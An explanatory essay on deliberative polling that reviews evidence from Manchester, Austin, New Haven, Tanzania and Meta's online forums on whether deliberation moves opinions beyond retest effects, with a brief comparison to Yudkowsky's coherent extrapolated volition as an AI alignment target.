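# Does deliberation move opinions toward reflective views? Evidence from deliberative polling

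## What is a deliberative poll, and what is it supposed to reveal?

A deliberative poll is an opinion survey that researchers give twice to the same random sample of the public: once before and once after the respondents have read balanced briefing material, discussed the issue in moderated small groups and questioned experts who disagree with one another. The group takes no decision. Each person fills in a private questionnaire, and the result is the difference between the earlier answers and the later ones. The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. He and his colleagues held the first deliberative poll in Manchester, England, in April 1994, where 301 British voters spent a weekend on what to do about crime. Fishkin's center at Stanford University now counts more than 150 such events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative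 Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

The results of deliberative polls matter beyond polling. Political philosophers have long supposed that people have more reflective views than the ones they give off the cuff, and that better conditions would bring those views out. Some AI researchers have proposed building the same assumption into the goals of advanced machines. Most of this writing relies on thought experiments, whereas deliberative polls put real people in better conditions, though only for a weekend, and record what happens to their opinions.

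### The trouble with ordinary polls

Respondents in an ordinary survey take about 15 seconds to answer a question, as the survey researcher Norman Bradburn noted in a conference paper, *Polls* (1998). That is long enough to recall an existing opinion, but people who don't have one form it on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a headline, the wording of the question or the previous question.

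Answers built this way are unstable. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same questions two years apart. The pattern was close to what one would see if a small part of the sample never changed its answers and a much larger part answered at random. Converse called the random answers "nonattitudes." In *Considered Opinions*, their account of the Manchester poll, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) think "minimal attitudes" is usually more accurate, because most people have given the matter a little thought. They also point out that on a typical issue roughly half of American respondents either admit they don't know where the Republican and Democratic parties stand or get the two the wrong way round.

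Fishkin argues that people know very little about what they are voting on because of what social scientists call rational ignorance. One vote among millions almost never changes an outcome, so no individual has much reason to spend evenings studying sentencing policy.

Some political scientists think people's ignorance about politics doesn't matter, and Luskin and colleagues separate two versions of their case. On the stronger version, people use shortcuts, such as the position of a party they trust, to reach the same preferences they would hold if well informed. On the weaker version, many individuals get their own preferences wrong, but their errors cancel, so the overall distribution of opinion is about right. A deliberative poll can test both versions by measuring gross change, the amount of individual movement, and net change, the shift in the group's average. If shortcuts work, informing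 people should produce little of either, whereas if errors cancel, it should produce plenty of gross change and hardly any net change.

### How the event works

Organizers interview a random sample before inviting anyone to the event, so that the first answers show opinion as it ordinarily is. In Manchester, interviewers completed 869 interviews, a response rate of 74 percent, and asked 49 questions about crime policy, most of them on five-point scales. The organizers then offered the respondents £50, an expenses-paid weekend at a good hotel, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question politicians on camera. Because the 301 who accepted had selected themselves, they might have differed from the people who stayed at home. Luskin and colleagues compared the two groups and found statistically significant differences on 14 of 102 items, nearly all small. But the participants already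 knew more, by 7 to 11 percentage points on several factual questions.

Some weeks before the event, participants then receive a briefing document that sets out the main proposals with the arguments for and against each. An advisory board of people with opposing stakes in the issue typically checks it for accuracy and balance. After receiving it, participants start to follow the news more closely and discuss the subject with family and friends. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, count these weeks as part of the treatment, but an unbalanced part, because people left to themselves mostly consult those who already agree with them.

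At the event, organizers randomly assign participants to small groups (ten to twenty people each in Manchester), so that people meet others they would not normally talk politics with. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages quiet members to speak, keeps talkative ones from dominating, and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. The groups then question panels of experts and politicians chosen to represent competing positions. The Manchester participants spent five and a half hours in their small groups and five hours questioning panels, three with crime experts and two with members of parliament from the three main parties. A group has to agree only on which questions to put to a panel, and it usually picks a question because its members disagree about the answer.

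At the end, everyone answers the original policy questions again, confidentially. Fishkin and Luskin think confidentiality matters because it makes people less likely to give the answers their group would like to hear.

Many deliberative polls add a control group, a separate random sample that answers the questions without deliberating. If a notorious crime fills the newspapers between the two surveys, it should affect the control group's answers too. Manchester had no randomly assigned control group, so its designers call it a quasi-experiment. Later events have had better controls. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* analyzes "America in One Room," a long weekend with more than 500 registered voters from across the United States. A control group answered the same questions before and after the event.

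One item from Manchester shows why the comparison is needed. On whether death is the most appropriate penalty for some crimes, the average answer barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79 on the five-point scale, yet 42 percent of the participants gave a different answer the second time. The averages don't show whether some of them thought hard and changed their minds in opposite directions, or whether they were answering half at random both times, as Converse's respondents seemed to.

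### Citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls and the better-known citizens' assemblies are both "mini-publics," the usual name for small groups that organizers assemble to resemble a population. Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen largely by lot, also hear evidence and discuss it with the help of facilitators, but they finish by voting on joint recommendations. British Columbia convened the first citizens' assembly in 2004 to consider a new electoral system. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion, among other subjects, and its recommendations led the government to call a referendum.

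An assembly is smaller than a deliberative poll and lasts far longer. In *Models of representative deliberative processes* (2020), a chapter of the OECD study *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė compared processes that public authorities had commissioned. The average assembly had 90 members, who met for 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks. The average deliberative poll had 226 participants and lasted 1.6 days. In the full study, the OECD advises at least four full days for any process meant to produce informed recommendations, and few deliberative polls last nearly that long.

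Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls each have an advantage for studying what deliberation does to opinions. Assembly members have time to ask for more evidence, take it home and come back with doubts. But they make recommendations jointly, and these may reflect compromise, fatigue or the wish to give the government something it can use. Assemblies often publish a minority report, but a majority vote does not show how any one member's mind changed. A deliberative poll records each participant's opinions before and after deliberation, which is why most of the evidence here comes from polls. The two designs can overlap in practice. In 2017 the South Korean government held a three-day deliberative poll of 471 citizens on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and followed their recommendation.

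### From considered opinions to reflective views

Fishkin has described the aim of deliberative polling in nearly the same words for more than thirty years. In a 1991 book, quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, he said the poll models what public opinion would be if people had "a more adequate chance" to weigh the issues. In *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, a study of a Hungarian event on unemployment, Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022) write about what the public would think under good conditions. Those conditions are accurate and balanced information, and discussion with people of differing views who feel free to express them.

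Fishkin and Luskin present the deliberative poll as an alternative to philosophers' thought experiments about what people would choose in some morally privileged situation. The best-known of these is John Rawls's "original position," in which people pick principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy. Small changes in how a philosopher describes such a situation can lead to very different principles, and nobody can check what people would actually choose in it. Fishkin and Luskin propose to create the situation with real participants and see what they conclude. They claim that the outcome has "some recommending force," and so some of the authority that Rawls claimed for his.

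To judge how much force a deliberative poll's results have, we need to distinguish considered opinions from reflective views. A considered opinion is what a person reports on a questionnaire after deliberating. A reflective view is what the same person would think after ideal information and reflection, which nobody has ever observed. Writers on deliberative polls easily move from claims about considered opinions to claims about reflective views. Fishkin and Luskin, for example, explain opinion change by saying that participants realize their initial positions "were not where they really wanted to be." They may be right, but the questionnaires recorded only what participants thought before they were invited and at the end of the weekend. The claim about what participants "really wanted" is an interpretation of the difference between those answers.

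Using a deliberative poll to learn the public's reflective views takes two inferences, and the first is stronger. The first goes from what 301 people in Manchester said after a weekend of deliberation to what the British public would say after the same weekend. Random sampling supports this inference, though less strongly because some people declined to come. The second goes from what people say after a weekend to what they would think after ideal reflection, and no sampling theory supports it. People could reflect for longer than two days. The organizers also chose the briefing, the experts and the questions, and different choices might have led to different opinions. Some philosophers doubt that there is a single opinion that ideal reflection would produce. Any case for the second inference has to come from the pattern of the opinion changes.

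Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, posed a more demanding version of the same question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he argued that a very powerful AI should be built to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever different people's extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, lists three ways to extend a person's wishes: more knowledge of the facts, more arguments considered, and better knowledge of oneself. A deliberative poll does a little of the first two. Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by their distance from the present person. At short distance, people would readily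 agree once someone explained the matter to them; at medium distance, they would need extended education and argument; at long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. A weekend of briefing and discussion covers the short distance and perhaps the start of the medium one. He allowed that the extrapolation might have no predictable result, which he called "spread," and wanted the AI to leave the question open in that case. We can check existing evidence for whether ordinary people's opinions show spread when they deliberate.

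### What the evidence would have to show

Luskin and colleagues accept that a change of opinion proves little in itself. They write that the change must come from learning and reflection, and must not be "merely random bouncing around" or the product of social pressure. These tests are a good start, but a claim about reflective views needs more of them.

1. Opinions must change by more than they would on retesting. People who answer a survey twice give some different answers even if nothing has happened in between (the retest effect), and events in the news move others.
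2. The change must come about by way of reasons: facts that people learned, arguments they heard, consequences they had not thought of. Deference to a confident neighbor does not count.
3. Its direction must be predictable. If a reflective view depends on a person's values and on the facts, then separate samples of the same public should move the same way under comparable conditions, and someone who knew the values and the facts should be able to say in advance which way.
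4. The new opinion must last once the person has gone home. Instability was the original complaint about survey answers, and an opinion that evaporates in a month has not cured it. Bradburn expected deliberated opinions to be quite stable, but he offered this as a prediction and had no data on it.
5. The new opinion must be better by some standard other than the fact that it came second. It might rest on fewer factual errors, for example, or fit better with the person's own stated values. Without such a standard the argument is circular: the later opinion is better because people deliberated, and deliberation is good because it leads to better opinions.

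A deliberative poll that finds no change has not necessarily failed. Bradburn expected opinions to change little on subjects such as abortion, where people have heard the arguments for years, and more on obscure ones such as census sampling. When Danes deliberated in 2000 about adopting the euro, voting intentions hardly moved, perhaps because those voters had already done their deliberating. Fishkin and Luskin attributed this to six earlier Danish referendums on European questions.

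The tests are separate because something other than reflection can pass nearly any one of them. A subtly slanted briefing document could move opinion well beyond the retest effect, in the same direction every time and for years, without making the new opinions any better than the old ones. Group pressure can produce large changes with no reasons behind them, and an opinion that lasts may be a prejudice. Good reasons, meanwhile, don't guarantee that opinions will move in a consistent direction or that the change will last. Two groups that start from the same facts may think of different considerations and reason sensibly to opposite conclusions. A woman who learns on Saturday that prison costs far more than she thought may change her mind for an excellent reason, then forget the figure by summer and drift back to her old view.

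A deliberative poll can improve participants' opinions without changing their policy preferences, for example by reducing their factual errors. It can also bring their preferences closer to their values in ways no one could have forecast. That second result would be welcome in a democracy, but much less useful to someone trying to infer people's reflective views without asking them, as any proposal to simulate public deliberation by computer must do.

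## How much do opinions change, beyond the effect of being asked twice?

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a deliberative poll. Thirty of them move up two points, 20 move down two, and the other 50 repeat their first answer. Gross change is large because half the group moved, but net change is small because the average rose by only 0.2 points (60 points up minus 40 down, divided by 100 people).

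Now suppose another 100 people fill in the same two questionnaires without deliberating, and 25 of them move up two points while 20 move down two. Their average rises by 0.1. The usual estimate of what deliberation did to the average is the deliberators' change minus the control group's:

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

Here the difference is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, half the change in the deliberators' answers alone. Gross change shrinks much more. Fifty deliberators moved, but so did 45 controls, which leaves five extra movers in a hundred. Because this is only a difference between groups, nobody can tell which of the 50 would have moved anyway, or whether some people who would have wavered at random moved for a good reason instead.

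Careless answering inflates gross change but has little effect on net change, because people who answer at random both times move up about as often as they move down. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, also consider net change more important for democracy, because an election comes out the same if equal numbers move in each direction. For a claim about reflective views, though, gross change matters just as much, because each person has their own reflective view. If one person drops her support for a policy on reflection and her neighbor takes it up, net change is zero even though both have moved to their reflective views.

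### Manchester, question by question

Luskin and colleagues compared the Manchester participants' answers to 52 questions before and after the weekend. These were the 49 questions on crime policy and three on disputed facts, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the 52. Chance alone would produce two or three such shifts. The table gives a selection, on scales where 5 means the strongest support.

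| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Participants who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
| Stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 | 53% |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% |
| Right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Police on duty should carry guns | 2.67 | 2.36 | 51% |
| More police on the beat | 4.50 | 4.33 | 41% |
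| Parents should spend more time with children | 4.37 | 4.61 | 42% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |
| Legalize soft drugs | 2.71 | 2.63 | 53% |

Luskin and colleagues report that participants became less punitive. Their answers shifted significantly on 12 of the 16 questions about punishment, always toward leniency. They also became more protective of suspects' rights and put less faith in policing. They came to favor better parenting and school discipline over tackling unemployment and poverty as ways to reduce crime. However, large majorities still wanted to bring back the death penalty and make prison life tougher.

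The largest shift on any five-point question was about half a point. Luskin and colleagues argue that a full-point shift would be nearly unattainable, because many people start near the position they would reach with full information and because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. That seems fair, and the drop from 3.68 to 3.19 on sending more offenders to prison is a real change in opinion.

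The gross figures are harder to interpret. On a typical question, a little over half the participants changed their answer, and 10 to 15 percent crossed from one side to the other. The average on the presumption of innocence did not move, yet 55 percent of participants changed their answer (last column of the table), more than on stiffer sentences, where the average fell by 0.39. If deliberation caused most of the individual changes, one might expect more of them on the questions where it visibly shifted the average.

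A calculation by Luskin and colleagues points the same way, though they made it to estimate how many people could plausibly switch sides completely. Their answer was roughly 30 percent at most. As a pessimistic case, they assumed that 30 percent of the people with a side to switch from were guessing both times, and half of those guessers would switch by chance. On these assumptions, guessing alone would make 12 percent of the whole sample change sides, which is about the share that did so on a typical question in Manchester.

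The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. Their knowledge of British politics in general did not improve. Luskin and colleagues grouped the policy questions under five headings. Under four of them, participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved about 7 to 10 percent of the scale further in the prevailing direction than those who answered none correctly. Small groups had a weaker influence. Moving a participant from the group with the lowest starting average to the group with the highest would have shifted that person's opinion by about 4 percent of the scale.

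Luskin and colleagues concluded that opinion change depended modestly on the small groups and rather more on learning. The evidence about learning is weaker than this suggests, because they measured what people knew at the end, not how much they had gained. They reasoned that a seven-question quiz cannot measure the gains of someone who already scores well. But they also report essentially the same results when they use knowledge at the start instead. Better-informed people therefore changed more, but this may be because they learned more over the weekend or because they are quicker to see what an argument implies.

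Manchester had no control group, so nobody can subtract a retest effect from these figures. Luskin and colleagues reply that nothing obvious in the news could explain the shifts, and that outside events would probably not have moved the best informed most. This is a reasonable argument against the influence of news, but a weaker one against a retest effect, which can occur without any news.

### How typical was Manchester?

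Later polls produced significant shifts about as often. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, Fishkin's 2009 book *When the People Speak* reported significant change on 72 percent of 58 indices (averages of several related questions) from nine national deliberative polls. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar and colleagues, 2010) reports significant change on 34 of 50 indices from seven polls. The average shift was 0.092, or about 9 percent of the scale if those indices ran from 0 to 1, as Manchester's did. Manchester's five indices moved by 0.034 to 0.062. Han and colleagues reviewed 22 polls and also found significant net change far more often than not.

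Fishkin's count compares participants' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of a control group. It also counts shifts that are statistically significant, whether or not they are large. When a few hundred people answer the same question twice, a shift of less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale can easily be significant.

Opinions seem to shift more when people know less beforehand. Across the seven polls, Farrar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between participants' prior knowledge and the average net change. That fits Bradburn's expectation that opinions on obscure topics would move most, though seven polls are very few for estimating a correlation.

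The first deliberative poll in the United States, the National Issues Convention, brought 459 people to Austin, Texas, in January 1996 to discuss the economy, foreign policy and the family. Pew Research Center's *Volatility Still to Come in New Hampshire* criticized the poll under the heading "The Big Poll That Didn't." Participants answered 81 questions both before and after the event, and opinion was essentially unchanged on 61 of them. For example, 56 percent opposed slowing the growth of Medicare spending before the event, and 55 percent did afterwards. On another 13 questions, participants only became surer of a view they already held. The balance of opinion shifted on the remaining seven. Pew Research Center took these results as evidence that ordinary polls had already been measuring robust opinions.

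Part of the disagreement is about what counts as change. A pollster wants to know whether the majority has switched, and by that standard the change in Manchester looks modest too, because the average answer crossed the midpoint on only 4 of the 45 five-point questions. But stable totals don't show that individual opinions are firm, as the Manchester answers on the death penalty illustrate. Luskin and colleagues report that most of the significant shifts in Austin held up when compared with two separate control groups.

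In a passage that Involve quotes at length, Fishkin responds to polls that find no change by arguing that untested opinions deserve a "deliberative discount," which we should lift once they survive good counterarguments. This is reasonable, but it means he would count both change and no change in favor of deliberation, so we cannot judge whether a deliberative poll has worked from the amount of change alone.

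Before-and-after totals can also miss some changes in opinion. In the Danish poll on the euro, support rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43, so the balance between the two sides moved little. But the share giving neither answer must have fallen from 18 percent to 1, and these people had formed an opinion rather than changed one. At least a fifth of the Danish participants also changed their minds more than once during the process, and surveys at the start and end would record at most one change for each of them.

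### People who change without deliberating

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. Both had the large control groups that Manchester lacked. The 2022 Meta Community Forum asked people in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces. Of those who completed both surveys, 6,342 had deliberated and 6,101 were controls. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, covered four countries, with 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls. In both forums, the controls took the surveys without deliberating or seeing briefing material, and everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

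Goyal and colleagues wanted to distinguish a group that moves in step from one whose members trade places. If every skeptic and every enthusiast moves halfway toward the average, opinions converge but the skeptics are still the skeptics. To detect trading places they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. Take any two people. If the one who favored a proposal more strongly at first still does so afterwards, the pair has kept its order; if the other person now favors it more, the pair has swapped. Then

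tau = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if no pairs swap order and 0 if half of them do, which is roughly what happens when people's second answers are unrelated to their first. The share of pairs that swapped is (1 − tau) ÷ 2.

They also measured variance, or how spread out opinions are, and mean reversion, the tendency of people with unusually high or low first answers to move back toward the average. The table gives each measure's median across questions and the number of questions on which opinions became more spread out.

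| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped (calculated from tau) | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

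Deliberators traded places more than controls did, and they did so very consistently: on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. But the difference is small next to what happened without any deliberation. In 2022, about 35 pairs in every 100 swapped among people who had only filled in a questionnaire twice. Deliberation added two or three more. (Some of these swaps are an artifact of ties. If two people both answer 7 the first time, and then one answers 7 and the other 6, the method counts them as having swapped half the time. This affects deliberators and controls alike.)

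Goyal and colleagues take the extra swapping as a sign that people reconsidered their positions and did not merely drift toward the middle. They may be right, but conformity within small groups can also lower tau. They calculated tau across all the participants in a forum, who had talked in hundreds of separate groups. If every group had followed its most confident member, opinions would have moved up in some groups and down in others, and people in different groups would have traded places. For better evidence about reasons, Goyal and colleagues turned to transcripts from a third event, which had no control group.

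Mean reversion can easily be mistaken for moderation caused by deliberation. Someone who answers 10 partly on a whim will probably give a lower answer next time, whatever happens in between. If everyone picked numbers at random both times, the measure would be about 0.71. The 2022 controls scored 0.582, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between people's first and second answers. Deliberation raised the score by about 0.02 in 2022 and 0.05 in 2023, so nearly all the apparent softening of extreme views would have happened without it.

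These answers are very unstable, and the topic may be part of the reason. Few people in 2022 had settled opinions about whether invisible moderators should patrol virtual-reality spaces. A control group asked about the death penalty would presumably change its answers less.

Most surprisingly, the variance of opinions fell among the 2022 controls on 69 of 71 questions, although these people had read nothing and talked to nobody as part of the event. Random answering can't explain this, because it would spread opinions equally at both surveys. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first survey prompted people to think on their own. Alternatively, people may choose milder numbers when they answer a second time. Whatever the cause, the controls converged more than the deliberators, whose variance fell by 4 percent. A researcher without a control group would have seen only that fall and reported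 that deliberation brings people together.

Deliberators' opinions changed less uniformly. In 2022 they converged on 43 questions and spread out on 28, sometimes by a good deal. In 2023 they converged on 40 of 44, and on 20 of those the variance fell by more than a tenth, compared with 6 questions among the controls. So deliberation has an effect beyond that of answering a survey twice, but whether it brought opinions together or drove them apart depended on the question.

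Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among deliberators and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among controls. Subtracting the controls' drop from the deliberators' gives a reduction of 2.2 percentage points due to deliberation. The same calculation gives 3.2 points for 2023. Goyal and colleagues left these answers out of their other calculations because a person who starts without an opinion has none to change.

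In 2010 Farrar and colleagues thought it conceivable but implausible that the first interview alone could produce the changes seen in deliberative polls. The Meta forums show that it produces a great deal of gross change and change in spread. They do not settle whether it also moves averages, because mean reversion, tau and the percentage change in variance would all stay the same if everyone moved up by a point. Fishkin's 72 percent is a claim about averages, and its best support comes from comparisons like the one in Austin, where most of the shifts remained after researchers allowed for the controls.

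### Who turns up

All of these figures describe people who agreed to take part. In Manchester, they made up only about a quarter of the random sample. Some of the people selected were never interviewed, and most of those interviewed did not attend. Recruitment has not become easier. Democracy Journal reports that the research organization NORC contacted 30,000 people for a more recent Stanford poll. About 40 percent said they would consider taking part, and some of them later dropped out.

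In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin rely on comparing participants with absentees to show that a sample is representative. In Manchester, this comparison was reassuring overall, but not on every question. Participants were more favorable to legalizing soft drugs, averaging 2.71 against the absentees' 2.45. The weekend moved participants' average on that question by only 0.08, less than the 0.26 gap between them and the absentees.

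A more basic limit is that the check covers what people thought and knew at the start, but not how readily they would have changed their minds. Someone who gives up a weekend to discuss sentencing policy with strangers may well be more open to persuasion than someone who declines. Luskin and colleagues recognized that this kind of bias would be worrying, and found that age, education, class and similar characteristics hardly predicted who changed. An excess of graduates, for example, is therefore unlikely to have distorted the result. Differences in curiosity or stubbornness, which the questionnaire did not measure, could still have done so.

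Participants' head start in knowledge is likely to have distorted the weekend's measured effect by only a tiny amount, in either direction. Luskin and colleagues suggest that it made the effect look smaller, since participants had less left to learn. But in their own results, better-informed people changed more, which suggests that the head start made the effect look larger. Participants began about six percentage points ahead on the seven factual questions. At the rate Luskin and colleagues estimated, a gap of that size corresponds to less than a hundredth of the opinion scale.

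One way to allow for unmeasured differences between participants and absent interviewees is to assume that the absent ones would not have changed their views even if they had attended. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell by 0.49 among the 301 participants, so under this assumption the average for all 869 interviewees would have fallen by 0.17, a shift toward leniency about a third as large.

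Dropout also weakens the comparison with controls. In America in One Room, 523 of 526 participants completed the second questionnaire, according to Participedia, but only 844 of 1,101 controls did. People who agree to attend may differ from controls who choose to reply. For the Meta forums, Goyal and colleagues report that people were assigned to deliberate at random, but they analyze only those who finished both surveys, and deliberators had to take part in online discussions before the second one.

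Most mini-publics are also small, with around 70 members or fewer, and even 200 people have trouble representing a complex population, according to DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023). The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed such bodies in the 1980s, wanted about a thousand members. Even if everyone invited took part, the margin of error on a 50–50 question would be about 12 percentage points either way for 70 people, 7 for 200 and 3 for a thousand.

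Changes in opinion are easier to estimate than levels, because each person's later answer can be compared with their earlier one. A poll of 200 people can therefore show that a weekend of deliberation made its participants less punitive without showing whether most of the public would want fewer people in prison after the same weekend.

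## Is it the information or the discussion that changes minds?

A change of opinion supports the case for deliberation only if it came about in the right way. Political scientist Michael Neblo's *Change for the Better?* points out that advocates usually argue that deliberation is attractive in theory and changes people's opinions in practice. To conclude that governments should hold more deliberations, they also have to assume that opinions change in the ways the theory describes, such as when people hear a better argument or see a problem from someone else's side. Deliberation wastes time and money if opinions change for morally irrelevant reasons, and it makes inequality worse if they change because dominant people get their way.

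Whether a change of opinion is evidence of people's reflective views depends on what caused it. If people in Manchester became less punitive because they found out how many prisoners Britain already had, their new answers are evidence of what better-informed Britons would think, but not if they were just being polite to organizers who seemed liberal.

A simple before-and-after survey can't show whether information or discussion changed people's minds, because a deliberative poll combines reading, talk at home, small groups, expert panels and a free weekend away. Some researchers have given different people different parts of the program. Others have looked within a single event for differences between the people who changed their minds and those who didn't.

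### Two topics in New Haven

In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend on two local questions. One was whether the regional airport should have more passenger flights, the same service as before or none. The other was whether towns should keep all the property tax from new businesses or share some of it with their neighbors. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* describes a randomized experiment built into the event. The organizers randomly assigned eight of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, while the other eight took the topics in the opposite order. Everyone answered the same questions by telephone before the event, on paper after the morning session, and on paper again at the end of the weekend.

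By the halfway point, everyone had received the same briefing document and had the same number of weeks to talk about both topics at home. The two halves of the sample differed only in which topic they had discussed that morning, so each can serve as a control group for the other. Any retest effect should be the same in both.

The table shows average opinions on scales from −1 to 1. On revenue sharing, a positive number means people preferred sharing (by voluntary agreement or with state incentives) to keeping all the money in their own town. On the airport, a positive number means they preferred expanding passenger service to ending it.

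| Topic and order | Before | Half-time | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, discussed in the morning | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Revenue sharing, discussed in the afternoon | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, discussed in the morning | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, discussed in the afternoon | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On revenue sharing the result is striking. Groups that discussed it in the morning moved 0.31 toward sharing, while the groups busy with the airport stayed where they were. In the afternoon those groups took up revenue sharing and moved by 0.32. (A second index compared voluntary sharing with compulsory sharing. On that one the half-time difference could easily be chance, though the afternoon difference could not.)

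On the airport, by contrast, support for expansion had fallen in both halves of the sample by the midpoint, and the gap between them was well within the range of chance. When the remaining groups discussed the airport in the afternoon, their average moved only slightly, back toward expansion. Farrar and colleagues infer that most of the change happened before the weekend, while people were reading and talking at home. That may be right, but the first interview was by telephone and the later ones on paper, which can affect answers, and the airport was in the news at the time. Comparing the two halves can't rule out causes like these, which could have affected both.

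Farrar and colleagues think the sessions affected opinions only on revenue sharing because people had already deliberated about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, correctly answering 39 percent of the factual questions about it, against 25 percent for revenue sharing. This fits the tendency across deliberative polls for opinions to shift more when people know less beforehand. But the explanation was proposed after the fact, and an airport differs from a tax arrangement in many ways besides newspaper coverage.

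J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, summarizes the experiment in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* and concludes that the deliberations drove most of the change on revenue sharing. This is true only if "deliberations" includes the experts, because every session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel. Among those who spent the morning on revenue sharing, the share of correct answers about it rose from 24 to 64 percent by the halfway point, compared with a rise from 27 to 34 percent among the others, who had the same briefing document. The New Haven experiment shows that the event did more than the briefing document, at least on an obscure topic, but not whether participants learned from the experts or from one another, or whether learning changed their opinions.

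### Information without discussion, and discussion without information

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, came closer to separating the effects of information and discussion. Tanzania had discovered offshore natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP, and the researchers studied what ordinary Tanzanians would do with it. Survey teams interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighborhoods, then showed a random 702 of them a half-hour video of arguments for and against various policies. They invited a random 401 of those viewers to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 attended. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 93 percent of the original sample by phone.

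The table compares each group with people in places where nobody saw the video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers were spread at the start.

| Effect on | Video only | Video and two-day event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for selling the gas abroad | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
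| Support for spending on social services | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People learned something from the video, but it had no detectable effect on any of the five opinions. The deliberative event changed at least three of them, with weaker evidence that it changed a fourth, on transparency. Tanzanians who wanted to spend the money soon rather than save it still wanted to afterward.

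Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, caused these changes, but they showed only that half an hour of information was not enough to cause them. The people who went to Dar es Salaam received two days of information, including sessions with experts, and learned about two and a half times as much as people who only watched the video. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers would have needed another group that questioned the experts for two days but never met in small groups.

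Neblo ran roughly the reverse experiment. In 1995 he had 270 students at six Midwestern universities discuss affirmative action, gay people in the armed forces and a flat income tax, in groups of five who already knew one another. The groups had no briefing documents, experts or moderators, and each had to reach a decision. The students gave their opinions privately five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion.

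The students' opinions on affirmative action changed a great deal. The number who thought it always illegitimate fell from 113 to 68, while the number who would give race or gender some weight, as long as merit came first, rose from 41 to 92. The recordings suggest this happened because opponents nearly always began by attacking quotas, and had little left to say once other students pointed out that two of the milder options on the list involved no quotas.

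Students' views on the flat tax showed no clear net change. They felt they didn't know enough to decide, and more than a third of the groups confused a flatter tax with a simpler one. So discussion alone can change minds when the members of a group already have the relevant knowledge between them, but not when none of them has it.

The study is limited because its participants were students and because reaching a joint decision may have influenced their later answers. Neblo also had no randomly assigned control group, though a comparison group of students who did not deliberate gave much more stable answers.

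### When the change happens

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Sandefur and colleagues. They studied a small citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They argue that people already do a good deal of "deliberation within" as they take in information, weighing the arguments in their own heads, and that theorists of deliberation have paid too much attention to talk.

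Part of the conflict is over what counts as deliberation. Farrar and colleagues counted the expert panels in New Haven as deliberation. If they had counted the panels as information, their results might have supported Goodin and Niemeyer.

The order of information and discussion also matters, because jurors who hear the evidence first may change their minds before discussion begins, which leaves less for discussion to change. The New Haven organizers randomized the order of the topics, but not the order of information and discussion within a topic.

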